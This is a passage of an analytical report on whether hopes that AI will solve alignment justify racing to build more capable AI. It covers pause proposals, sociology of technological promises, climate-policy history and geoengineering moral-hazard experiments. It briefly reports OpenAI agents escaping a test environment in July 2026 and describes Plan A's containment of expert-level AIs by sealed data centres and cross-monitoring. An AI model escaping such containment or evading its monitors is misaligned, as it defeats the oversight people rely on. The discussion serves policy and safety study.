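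Fast AI progress could explain both the hope and the fear, because it makes an automated alignment researcher look achievable and brings the danger closer. The same people might then express both without either causing the other. Their warnings are still strong evidence that people can expect AI to solve alignment and still worry about it, but they can't show how worried those people would be without that expectation. Christiano doesn't trust any single current method to control superintelligence, and he might want a much longer pause if he had no hope that AI would find a better one.

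## Whether the promise justifies building more capable AI first

People who hope that AI will solve alignment can treat that hope as a reason to hurry. If human researchers are too slow and a more capable AI could do much of the work, building that AI soon looks like a safety measure. Fortune reports that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement, but some people hope it will bring a breakthrough in alignment.

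Getting from "AI can help solve alignment" to "build more capable AI soon" takes four more claims, which people often leave unstated:

1. Present models are too weak to help enough.
2. AI will become good enough at alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use.
3. The developer that builds this AI will then turn it to safety.
4. If that developer waits, a rival will get there first.

### Who has made these claims

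Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon explain how models generalise without help from more powerful AI. Bostrom (2026) argues more broadly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that safety research will make only moderate progress until researchers can study and use the real system. But Chen and colleagues' agents, which ran on an existing model, reduced ten measurable faults. Present models may be too weak for conceptual research, though nobody has shown that a more capable model would be good at it.

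Leike comes closest to claiming that AI will be useful before it is dangerous, since he thinks a trustworthy model that matches human alignment researchers is in sight. Two of Pachocki's observations give reason to doubt that usefulness will come first. He writes that an AI can be very dangerous without beating people at everything, and that current training improves easily measured skills faster than others. Hacking is easy to score, unlike much alignment research, and he says models are becoming superhuman at hacking.

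OpenAI has said it intends to use its AI for safety work. Its goals include building an automated researcher and, in Pachocki's words, "iterating with it on the alignment problem". But Cotra noted that no leading company has said how much of its AI labour it would redirect to safety.

Many people have claimed that rivals will keep building more capable AI if one developer stops. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". He adds that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause is out of reach without China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would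 happen without him. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Three different conclusions

The four claims could support continuing at the current pace, racing ahead, or advancing to a chosen level and stopping there to use the AI for safety. Each policy depends on the claims in a different way.

| Claim | Carry on at the current pace | Race ahead | Advance, then stop |
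|---|---|---|---|
| Present models are too weak | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| AI is useful before it is dangerous | Needed | Needed | Needed, and people must know when to stop |
| The developer turns the AI to safety | Needed, alongside other work | Needed, even with a rival close behind | Needed in full |
| A rival would get there first | Needed, unless delay has another cost | Needed, and the rival must be less careful | Must be false, or an agreement must restrain the rival |

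Someone who believes only the first three claims has no reason to object to slower progress, because it would lead to the same useful AI with more time to prepare for it. To defend the current pace, they have to show that delay does harm, either because of a rival or because people are going without something AI could give them.

A developer that races because its rivals are close will also have little time to turn to safety later. Suppose it is six months ahead and needs a year of safety work once it has the useful AI. If it stops for that year, it loses the lead it raced to keep. A developer two years ahead could stop for a year and stay ahead, but it had much less reason to race. Racing therefore helps only if it lengthens the lead enough to leave time for the safety work, and rivals may respond by speeding up too.

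### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

Bostrom's case for speed applies even without a rival. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery, where a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it would kill everyone exceeded about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, more than the current 40.

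The same reasoning gives a rough rule for when to wait. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of delay. If the risk from launching is 20%, those people lose an 80% chance of a good outcome, so a year's delay lowers the average person's chance by 2 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile only if a year of safety work cuts the risk by more than that. People should therefore keep building if a year's work before the AI exists would cut the risk only from 20% to 19%, but pause once the AI is finished if a year's work with it would cut the risk from 20% to 10%.

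Bostrom expects this sort of difference. He describes a "safety windfall" once researchers have a system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. In his model, safety research then progresses very rapidly for several weeks or months and fast for perhaps another year, before returns diminish. For many of the values he tries, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. In some cases, the best policy even includes speeding up to reach the windfall sooner.

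These results depend heavily on which people the calculation counts. Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper, which did count them, found that even very long delays could be best if they reduced the risk of extinction. He also assumes the rates of safety progress, because nobody has measured them. His model attaches the risk to launching the system, which assumes that people can safely hold and study it beforehand. The escape of OpenAI agents from a test environment in July 2026 weakens that assumption.

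### Stopping by agreement

Advancing and then stopping would be more cautious if governments enforced the stop. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

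The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries locate nearly all AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment.

The plan does not require these AIs to be fully aligned. People would keep them in sealed data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. Alexander says that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the plan still depends on AI at the chosen level of capability being useful but not yet dangerous.

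Alexander also explains why the plan doesn't stop AI development today. Agreements collapse, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. The planners estimate that 1.5% of chips would stay hidden, which might be enough for a secret project to set off an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Training also gets cheaper, until too many people can do it for anyone to monitor them all. Alexander argues that if a pause can't last forever, people should use the time to get AI's help.

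Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* accepts the basic logic but warns that the plan could make a broken agreement far more dangerous. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

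Plan A's safeguard is to let each country destroy the other's data centres if it cheats. Forethought doubts that leaders would do this, since they would lose their own data centres in return and might have to destroy most of the new AI-run economy. It leans towards freezing the supply of computing power first and improving software slowly, because governments could add chips later much more easily than remove them. How much this objection matters depends on how likely extinction is without a plan. A faster intelligence explosion can't make things much worse if extinction is already 99% likely, but it can if the risk is 10%.

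### Whether automation makes a long pause unnecessary

Scher and colleagues, who work on governance at MIRI, want governments to stop before AI reaches that level. Their draft agreement would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several existing models already exceed, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research into better AI algorithms and require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in monitored facilities. People could keep using current AI. The halt might last decades, until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.

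One objection is that automated research could shorten those decades. If AI can do in two years what would take people thirty, the world needs only a short pause at the right moment.

Scher and colleagues write that using AI to solve alignment might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are now, but that relying on it would be "an irresponsible gamble". The first human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them brings back the danger that the research was supposed to remove. The early systems must also be either aligned or controlled well enough that people can get honest work out of them anyway. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely, and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

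They add that even if alignment were solved, governments would still want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can end early than for a short one that proves inadequate, because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

The argument about weak and strong systems is their best, because it applies even if automated research is possible. Anthropic's 2026 experiments weaken it somewhat, but the experiments used problems whose solutions could be scored, and the paper is mostly concerned with problems that appear only in much more capable systems. The case for a long halt is also weak in one respect, since Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist and that the agreement might fail. If the agreement lasted only five years, the world would have had five years of research from today's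 AI, when stronger AI might have done far more.

### Whether to save the pause for later

That worry leads to the argument that pausing too early wastes a pause that would do more good later. In 2023, *Pause For Thought* described a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers could do better work because they would have more advanced AI to experiment on. It would be short so that less careful developers couldn't catch up. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has usually thought of pausing as using up a limited resource. He hesitates to say "pause now", but he supports efforts to bring a pause closer.

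The argument for building more capable AI first depends on how much AI would speed up alignment research and how likely a later pause is. If, hypothetically, AI made this research five times faster, a one-year pause later would be worth five years of research at today's speed. In terms of research alone, a later pause with more than a one-in-five chance of happening would then be better than a certain one-year pause today. But if the later pause never happens, the world loses those five years of research and may also get a superintelligence that nobody can control.

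Scher and colleagues think people could easily miss the moment to stop, because no reliable method predicts when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Stopping also becomes harder with time. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. The computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below even the level the agreement would monitor. AI that automated AI research could speed up this decline. Companies would also lobby harder against stopping because such AI would be worth so much money, although mass job losses might turn voters against them.

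A company acting alone can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, so pausing early leaves it less time to pause later. Countries that agreed to stop together would not face that limit, and the inspectors and chip records they set up for one pause would make another easier, though an early pause that achieved nothing visible could discredit the idea of pausing. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for a single developer than for governments, and even a government that prefers to wait has to start now on building the means to stop later.

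### What drives the racing

Developers had reasons to race before anyone promised that AI would solve alignment. Pachocki writes that around 2017, OpenAI saw how consistently its systems improved with more computing power. It sought much more computing power because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. OpenAI published its plan for automated alignment research about five years later.

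Companies now give mostly similar reasons. Altman and Pachocki call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape". Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that they could help defend against other AI. Profit matters too. When Anthropic warned about self-improvement in June 2026, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public, according to Fortune, so a long pause could have cost its investors a lot of money.

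The promise of automated alignment probably has little effect on the overall speed of AI development. It has more influence on what companies build, since Pachocki gives it as one reason for prioritizing self-improvement over mathematics. It may also make racing easier to accept for employees who would otherwise object, but nobody has measured that. These conclusions rely on companies' own accounts of their motives. Still, Pachocki's candour about competition is more believable because solving alignment would be a more flattering motive than staying ahead of rivals.

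Better evidence would come from seeing how a developer reacts when one of its reasons disappears.

| Main reason for speed | If rivals verifiably stopped | If AI proved useless for alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment | Continue to a useful level, then stop | Slow down |
| Competition | Slow down | Carry on |
| Profit | Carry on | Carry on |
| Defence against other AI | Slow down as the threat stopped growing | Carry on |

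Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did so fits best with competition as its reason for hurrying, but the statement is untested. OpenAI's pause after its security breach has no bearing on whether AI can do alignment research. Records of what executives discussed before approving large training runs would help establish developers' reasons. So would a public commitment to stop at a particular level of capability and to slow down if AI failed specified tests of alignment research. If the AI failed and the developer kept going at the same speed, that would show that automated alignment was not the developer's reason for hurrying.

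## How promises about technology change what people do

A promise about technology can change what people do even if it is nobody's main reason for acting. It can influence which projects investors fund, for example, or which experts a government consults. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study these effects and mostly leave aside whether a forecast is right. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking at the future instead of into it. They study how people use claims about the future to raise money, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty today.

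According to the economic sociologist Jens Beckert, such claims matter in business because nobody can calculate the odds for something that has never existed, so people act as if some imagined future will come true. He calls these beliefs "fictional expectations". *The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan, 2019) lists four effects that Beckert describes in *Imagined Futures*. Fictional expectations give people a common focus, and they affect the future by affecting what people do now. They can inspire inventions because present facts don't limit them. They also influence who gets money, which gives people a reason to fight over them. Beckert (2021) later argues that organisations owe much of their power to their ability to make an imagined future credible.

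### How a promise becomes a requirement

In *Promising technology*, van Lente (1993) argues that people turn promises into requirements. A promise usually starts vague, which makes it easy for many people to support. Supporters then want to know what the technology will do, so its promoters name particular functions, and these become the goals of a funded project. The project's staff then have a duty to deliver what was only a hope. At the Dutch chemical company Akzo, van Lente found that expectations shaped a project's research agenda and protected the project. He also studied membrane technology, where a field formed around something that might one day exist.

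Moore's Law is the best-known promise of this kind. It began as a forecast that chipmakers would keep fitting more components onto a chip, and companies then planned their research to keep up with it. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* reports that circuit densities doubled every 18 to 24 months for almost 40 years, and calls this by far the most successful case of matching progress to past promises.

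Most promises go less well. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. In the early 1990s, new genetic techniques seemed to offer a way to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs. A leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. According to one researcher, a large drug company invested heavily because transplant patients would need drugs to suppress their immune systems. Kidney patients' associations also pushed hard for the technology.

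The promise of animal organ transplants also narrowed the expertise on one regulator's committee. He told Brown and Michael that it included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone had expected whole organs. Researchers were also interested in transplanting animal cells into the brain, but nobody on the committee specialised in that.

Once people have organised themselves around a promise, doubting it becomes harder. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, write that promises can make a new technology appear necessary. A sceptic then seems to be obstructing something everyone needs. The sociologist Kornelia Konrad adds that people interpret a project's results in light of the expectations those results were supposed to test, so a disappointing experiment need not lower their expectations.

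Ten years later, nearly everyone Brown and Michael interviewed thought the early hopes for xenotransplantation had been naive. But people can learn that one promise was false without becoming more careful about the next. A kidney surgeon who had lived through the disappointment now expected stem cells to advance quickly, because he saw no reason to expect the same biological obstacles. A biotechnology researcher, by contrast, predicted that stem cells would hit the "same brick walls", and blamed the pressure scientists face to exaggerate when they need money.

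Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and public officials usually bear the consequences of a later failure. They conclude that little stops entrepreneurs from exaggerating. This comes close to moral hazard, although investors choose to take part, unlike the public in the case of AI. The evidence is a small set of interviews, and people tend to revise their memories of what they expected once they know the outcome.

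### When acting on a claim changes whether it is true

A claim is performative when making or using it helps to change the thing it describes. The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that saying "I promise" is the act of promising. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied the idea to finance. In *Is Economics Performative?*, he explains that calling economics performative means arguing that it affects the economy as well as describing it.

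MacKenzie distinguishes four cases, which also fit claims about automated alignment.

| Kind | Meaning | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People use the claim | A company includes automated alignment in its safety plan |
| Effective performativity | Using the claim changes what happens | Funders move money into automated research |
| Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes | Using the claim makes it more accurate | The extra money makes success more likely |
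| Counterperformativity | Using the claim makes it less accurate | Developers skip preparation because they expect success, so the fix fails |

MacKenzie's main example is a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. When traders used the formula to look for underpriced or overpriced options, their buying and selling moved prices closer to what it predicted. The same theory led to "portfolio insurance", in which investors sold shares as prices fell. MacKenzie suggests that this selling may have worsened the crash of October 1987, and so helped cause the sudden price movements that the theory assumed would not happen.

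Suppose a company correctly estimates that automated alignment has a 60% chance of working if everyone keeps preparing for it as planned. Publishing the estimate might attract enough good researchers to raise the chance to 70%. It might also reassure other people so much that they abandon some of the preparation, which would lower the chance to 50%. In both cases, people's reactions would make the estimate wrong even though it was right when the company published it.

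Critics think the idea explains too little or too much. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, notes that every market is "performed" in the weak sense that people produce it, but that this is not very interesting. At the other extreme, MacKenzie himself rejects as "crude" the view that any formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it. *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) examined US government auctions of radio spectrum and found that they had not made auction theory true in any meaningful way. Similarly, confidence in AI can attract funding for alignment research, but it can't make a flawed alignment method work.

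Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, complains that when a prediction fails, believers in performativity label the case counterperformative, which he calls "suspiciously convenient for retrospective story-telling". This is a good objection, because a theory that counts a promise as powerful whether or not it comes true rules nothing out. To test the theory, researchers would have to say in advance which effect they expect, and then check each link between the promise and the result.

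In *Performativity*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki raises a separate problem, that the term "performativity" blurs the difference between constituting something and causing it. For example, OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge constituted a commitment, but we would need other evidence to tell whether it caused anyone to do more safety work, or less.

### Who is most confident

According to *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), the people most confident in a technology are those who are committed to it and use the research but don't do the research themselves. MacKenzie had found this pattern in his earlier work on the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The researchers are quite uncertain, because they know how many things can go wrong in a test. Outsiders who dislike the technology or support a rival one are uncertain too. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against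 distance from the research.

In AI, this middle group would include executives, product managers, policy staff, and officials who depend on a company's safety case. The model predicts that they will trust automated alignment more than the researchers who run the experiments do. Anthropic's announcement of Chen and colleagues' study dropped "well-characterized" from the study's title, which is a small example of how that could happen.

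Leike doesn't fit the model well, because he works close to the research and is one of the most optimistic people in the field. Brown and Michael met the same difficulty with scientists who made strong public claims for their own inventions. They argue that such scientists have two roles, knowing the uncertainties as researchers but using the research to attract investment as entrepreneurs. Leike also leads a team and has had to recruit for it. But having two roles could explain almost anything a scientist might say, so it would be better to ask a company's staff the same question in private and compare the answers by job.

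Brown and Michael also found that the trough narrows with time. Fewer people remained certain about xenotransplantation as its problems became obvious. People might not gradually lose certainty about a promised alignment method in the same way if its worst flaws appeared only in a superhuman system.

### Thirty years of climate promises

McLaren and Markusson's 2020 paper, *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, divides the history of climate policy and its promised technologies into five phases. In each phase, governments and their advisers described the goal differently, and different technologies seemed likely to deliver it.

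| Phase | How people described the goal | Promised technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Around the Rio summit, 1992 | A stable climate | Energy efficiency, larger carbon sinks such as forests, nuclear power |
| Around the Kyoto summit, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture and storage |
| Around the Copenhagen summit, 2009 | A concentration of carbon dioxide in the air | Carbon capture combined with burning plants for energy |
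| Between Copenhagen and Paris | A total budget of carbon | A range of ways to remove carbon from the air |
| Since the Paris Agreement, 2015 | A limit on warming | Carbon removal |

McLaren (2020), in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, acknowledges that the changing climate goals might seem to reflect better science. He and Markusson argue that these changes also helped governments put off cutting emissions.

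For example, a country that has promised to cut its emissions by 20% in ten years has to start soon. If its target is instead a carbon budget of 500 units, it can emit 600 now by assuming that someone will later remove 100. The budget still balances on paper, but the country is relying on equipment that nobody has built.

Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions*, made this complaint about the computer models that advise governments. According to the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, many of the models assumed that companies would begin removing carbon on a massive scale within the decade, although the technologies were at best experimental. Anderson and Peters called the technologies "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" rather than an insurance policy. They supported researching and possibly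 using them, but wanted governments to plan emissions cuts as if carbon removal would not work at scale. They wrote that doing otherwise would be "a moral hazard par excellence".

They also found it disturbing that policy discussions almost never mentioned carbon removal, even though the scenarios depended on it. Because the modellers had already assumed carbon removal, officials who trusted their results relied on it without knowing. The charge can therefore still apply to officials who had never heard of the technology. Something similar could happen in AI if an official accepts a safety case whose conclusion depends on a later model fixing a problem. Officials' statements about automated alignment would not reveal this reliance.

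Some scientists objected in a letter to *Science*. According to Geoengineering Monitor, they compared carbon removal to a life preserver, which people should throw to someone who is drowning even though it may not save him. Anderson and Peters replied that relying on carbon removal was more like letting someone jump into a raging torrent after telling him about a rescue device that nobody had developed yet. A government could accept both comparisons, since the first supports developing carbon removal and the second warns against emitting more in the expectation that it will work.

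Neither comparison is evidence that the promises delayed anything. McLaren and Markusson infer the promises' influence from how targets, models and technologies changed together over time. In a statement published by Lancaster University, they say that technological promises have delayed climate action for forty years. In the abstract of their paper, they argue more cautiously that the co-evolution of the three "enabled policy prevarication". In the paper's conclusion, which Ensia quotes, they encourage other researchers to examine "the potential relationship" between delay and new promises.

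The cautious wording fits the evidence better. Governments that wanted to avoid expensive cuts could have used whatever technology was available as an excuse, and without one they might have found a different excuse. Anderson's explanation is consistent with this, since he says carbon removal is appealing because it delays politically difficult policies. In that case governments were reluctant before they heard the promise, although it may still have made their reluctance easier to defend. To separate the promise's effect from that of existing reluctance, researchers would need to compare similar governments that did and did not hear the promise. Experiments on climate engineering can make a similar comparison between individuals, but they can't test thirty years of government policy.

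### Predictions for promised alignment

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses essays by AGI companies as "vanguard visions", in which the people closest to a technology claim the authority to say which futures are possible and which are desirable. It observes that the essays combine a grand picture of civilisation with specific technical claims, partly to make the picture credible. It draws on *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) for the idea that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true.

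On that account, promising automated alignment should produce some safety work that would not otherwise exist. OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team was an example. Van Lente's theory suggests that such a promise lasts when other people insist on it, and outsiders had no way to enforce the compute pledge. OpenAI's later goal of an automated research intern fared better. This may be because investors and customers have obvious reasons to want progress towards it, though two promises from one company are weak evidence.

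The promise could also leave everyone waiting. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games around emerging nanotechnologies* studied nanotechnology for drug delivery and large-area electronics. It found that broad, open-ended promises influenced policymakers, but that companies were reluctant to invest in particular products because nobody had said what the eventual demand would be. "AI will do the alignment research" is similarly open-ended. Unless someone specifies which problems the AI will work on and who will check its answers, an outside group has little reason to train reviewers or build tests for it. More specific promises should therefore lead to more preparation. This prediction is wrong if developers set detailed requirements and still prepare no more than before.

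The sociology of expectations also predicts that the promise will narrow what people count as safety work, as happened on the xenotransplantation committee. Großmann does not use this framework, but he worries about a similar narrowing. He argues that alignment can't be understood apart from the environment in which a system operates, and quotes Anthropic's remark that coordination between AI systems does not arise naturally from aligning each of them. A laboratory of automated researchers could become very good at correcting single models while nobody studied how thousands of models behave together.

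Konrad's point about interpreting results suggests that people who believe in the plan to have AI solve alignment will find it hard to accept failure. If an automated researcher does poor conceptual work, they can say the model was not capable enough and the next one will do better. They may be right, but if they treat every success as evidence for the plan and every failure as a sign that it needs a bigger model, no experiment can count against it. Developers could avoid this by stating before an experiment what result would make them change the plan.

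Judging by climate history, people will also replace a missed goal with a different one. OpenAI's newer dates are for automating research, not for aligning superintelligence, and Leike has also moved to a nearer target. Such a change can be reasonable, just as climate scientists had good reasons to calculate carbon budgets. The change becomes suspicious if it lets a developer postpone work that the old goal required, such as convincing other researchers that the developer can align a superintelligence.

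## Experiments on whether promised fixes weaken support for precaution

To test whether a promised fix makes people less careful, researchers tell only a randomly chosen group of participants about the fix. They then ask all participants how much they would pay to tackle the problem in the ordinary way, or which policies they would support.

Nobody appears to have tested whether telling people that AI will solve alignment changes their support for regulation or a pause. Most of the evidence concerns solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Researchers usually describe a version that sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, much as a volcano does. Solar geoengineering would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so scientists who study it want it used alongside emissions cuts.

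### Balanced descriptions of a fix

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk and her colleagues (2016) gave 658 people in Germany €10 each. They could keep the money or spend some of it on carbon offsets, which cost €1 for each 50-kilogram cut in carbon dioxide emissions. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about how solar geoengineering works and its benefits and risks. Another read extra material on future warming, to check that a longer text didn't affect people by itself.

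People who read only the basic text bought 4.0 offsets on average, and those who read about solar geoengineering bought 4.6. That difference could easily be due to chance. When the team adjusted for attitudes, education and other characteristics, the estimated increase was 0.77 offsets. If the information had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about 1% of the time (p = 0.011).

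The adjustment may have distorted the result. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* that the adjustment used answers people gave after reading the texts, such as how strongly they felt a duty to cut emissions. If reading about geoengineering had changed that feeling, comparing people who felt it equally would undo some of the random assignment. Merk's team also excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly because they had rushed or had answered "don't know" to an important question. The experiment is better evidence that people didn't reduce their efforts than that they increased them.

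An American experiment has the same weakness. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 people how they would vote on a hypothetical carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among people who had read about solar geoengineering and 65.5% among those who hadn't. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for several factors, including how effective people thought the tax would be, which they had asked about after the reading.

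People may also give the answers they think researchers want. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, therefore hid the purpose of their experiment. They had 2,284 Americans each read three short texts. Two were about abortion and gene editing, and the third was about solar geoengineering, ordinary emissions cuts or racism, depending on the participant's group. Participants could then give up to 30 pence of their earnings to a charity and click on links to real petitions. The climate charity received donations from 15.4% of those who read about geoengineering, 14.3% of those who read about emissions cuts and 14.8% of those who read about racism.

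Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out, and concluded that reading about geoengineering changed the chance of giving to the climate charity by less than 5 percentage points in either direction. Only about 15% of people gave anything to it, so a 5-point fall would mean losing a third of the donors. Support for a carbon tax was slightly lower in the geoengineering group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

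Antoan and colleagues avoided the adjustment problem by measuring people's existing views before showing them anything about solutions. They surveyed 2,509 Americans about eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and subsidies for renewable energy. Some read about solar geoengineering, some about cutting emissions, some about both and some about neither. None of the texts significantly changed average support for the policies.

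| Experiment | What it measured | Difference after hearing about solar geoengineering | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merk, Germany, 658 people | Offsets bought, out of 10 | +0.6, not significant | +0.8 (p = 0.011) |
| Cherry and colleagues, US, 1,571 people | Votes for a carbon tax | +3.2 points (p = 0.172) | +3.5 points (p = 0.040) |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, US, 2,284 people | Gifts to a climate charity | +0.6 points | +0.6 points (p = 0.711) |
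| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, same people | Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | −0.09 | −0.08 (p = 0.083) |
| Antoan and colleagues, US, 2,509 people | Support for eight policies, when people also read about cutting emissions | | +0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.099) |

Two other experiments had similar results. In a 2016 survey summarised by Antoan and colleagues, Fairbrother found that hearing about solar geoengineering did not significantly change British people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy. Merk and Wagner tested climate messages on about 340,000 people on Facebook and found that mentioning solar geoengineering or carbon removal mostly did not change how likely people were to support a large American environmental charity. Wagner still thinks that every climate technology comes with some "green moral hazard", as he told Anthropocene in *Does discussing geoengineering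 derail climate action?* (2024).

These results don't rule out small effects. Cherry and colleagues had roughly 785 people in each group, so a simple comparison of votes had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it was about 7 points or more. A promise that reduced support for the tax by 3 points would probably have gone unnoticed, although a difference that small can decide a referendum.

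The groups that responded also differed between experiments. In the carbon tax experiment, support rose by 6 or 7 points among people with egalitarian or communitarian outlooks, most of whom already favoured the tax. By contrast, Antoan and colleagues found signs that support rose most among people who had not been very worried about climate change. These results are too inconsistent to predict which groups a promise about AI would reassure.

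### When the fix is frightening

Learning about a fix can make people more careful if the fix sounds bad enough. A diabetic whose doctor mentions amputating a foot may start taking his diet seriously, perhaps because he concludes that his illness is worse than he thought, or because he wants to avoid the amputation.

Merk's team tried to separate these two reactions. After reading about solar geoengineering, 42% of people said they were more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% were less alarmed. But people whose alarm hadn't changed bought about as many extra offsets as those who had become more alarmed. The team therefore favours the other explanation, that people cut emissions to make geoengineering less likely. It also cites a rise in purchases among people who opposed or were unsure about laboratory research on the technology.

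Purchases also rose among people who had no objection to the research, which fits less well with the explanation that fear of the technology drove the increase. Merk and her colleagues reply that someone can approve of research and still hope nobody uses the technology. That is reasonable, but if supporters and opponents of the research are both expected to buy more, comparing the two groups can't show whether fear is the cause.

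Antoan and colleagues asked about the fear directly and found that people who had read about solar geoengineering were more likely to agree that, without emissions cuts now, the world might have to use "unproven technologies with harmful consequences". The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, a fifth of the typical spread in answers. These readers were also less likely to believe that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts. Reading about geoengineering weakened that belief more than reading about emissions cuts did.

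Participants read about the technology's risks as well as its potential as a remedy, and the text said that cutting emissions would not immediately repair the atmosphere. Their beliefs changed, but this hardly affected which policies they supported, so measuring only beliefs would have overestimated the text's practical effect.

Fear can also reduce support for precaution. In a 2019 American experiment by Raimi and colleagues, people who read that geoengineering would be disastrous saw it as riskier but also became less supportive of cutting emissions. A frightening description of automated alignment might similarly lead some people to demand regulation and others to give up.

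### When the fix sounds complete

Raimi's experiment also gives the best evidence that an optimistic promise can make people less cautious. Some participants read a description of solar geoengineering suggesting that "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change (quoted in Antoan et al.). These participants worried less about climate change and supported emissions cuts less.

Presenting geoengineering as a partial solution did less to weaken support. Antoan and colleagues report that a moderate description did not reduce support, while Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo say the same experiment found a reduction under every description, though its size and significance varied. They agree that the wording mattered. This helps explain why later experiments, which mostly used balanced texts, found so little effect.

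Carbon removal may be a closer comparison for AI alignment than dimming the sun, because it sounds less alarming. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues surveyed 984 Americans in 2017 and found that reading about some kinds of carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening. People who felt less threatened supported emissions cuts less. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect.

This was an indirect effect, which is different from an overall fall in support. Suppose that feeling safer lowers support by 3 points, but reading about any climate solution raises it by 2 points because it makes action seem worthwhile. The indirect effect is a loss of 3 points, but overall support falls by only 1. In the carbon removal survey, positive effects offset some of the losses.

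The same researchers, including Hart, Campbell-Arvai and Raimi, later became less worried after running two more experiments to see whether the mixed results came from differences in how people described carbon removal. One used a national survey, and the other varied whether people read about carbon removal, the effects of climate change, both or neither. According to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022), the effects were very small or absent. Hart said that communicators "shouldn't be overly concerned" that discussing carbon capture would weaken support for climate policy.

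His advice assumes that communicators describe the technology fairly. Merk and Wagner found exceptions to their null result when they used extreme messengers and framings, and a company selling a technology has reasons to exaggerate. Even careful wording can be too vague to help. Markusson and colleagues argue in *Beyond 'doing both'* that the common phrase "we need to do both" does little to stop carbon removal from delaying emissions cuts, because it doesn't explain what doing both would involve. They recommend saying that carbon removal can play only a relatively minor part. They did not test this argument in an experiment, but it agrees with Raimi's finding that partial solutions reassure people less.

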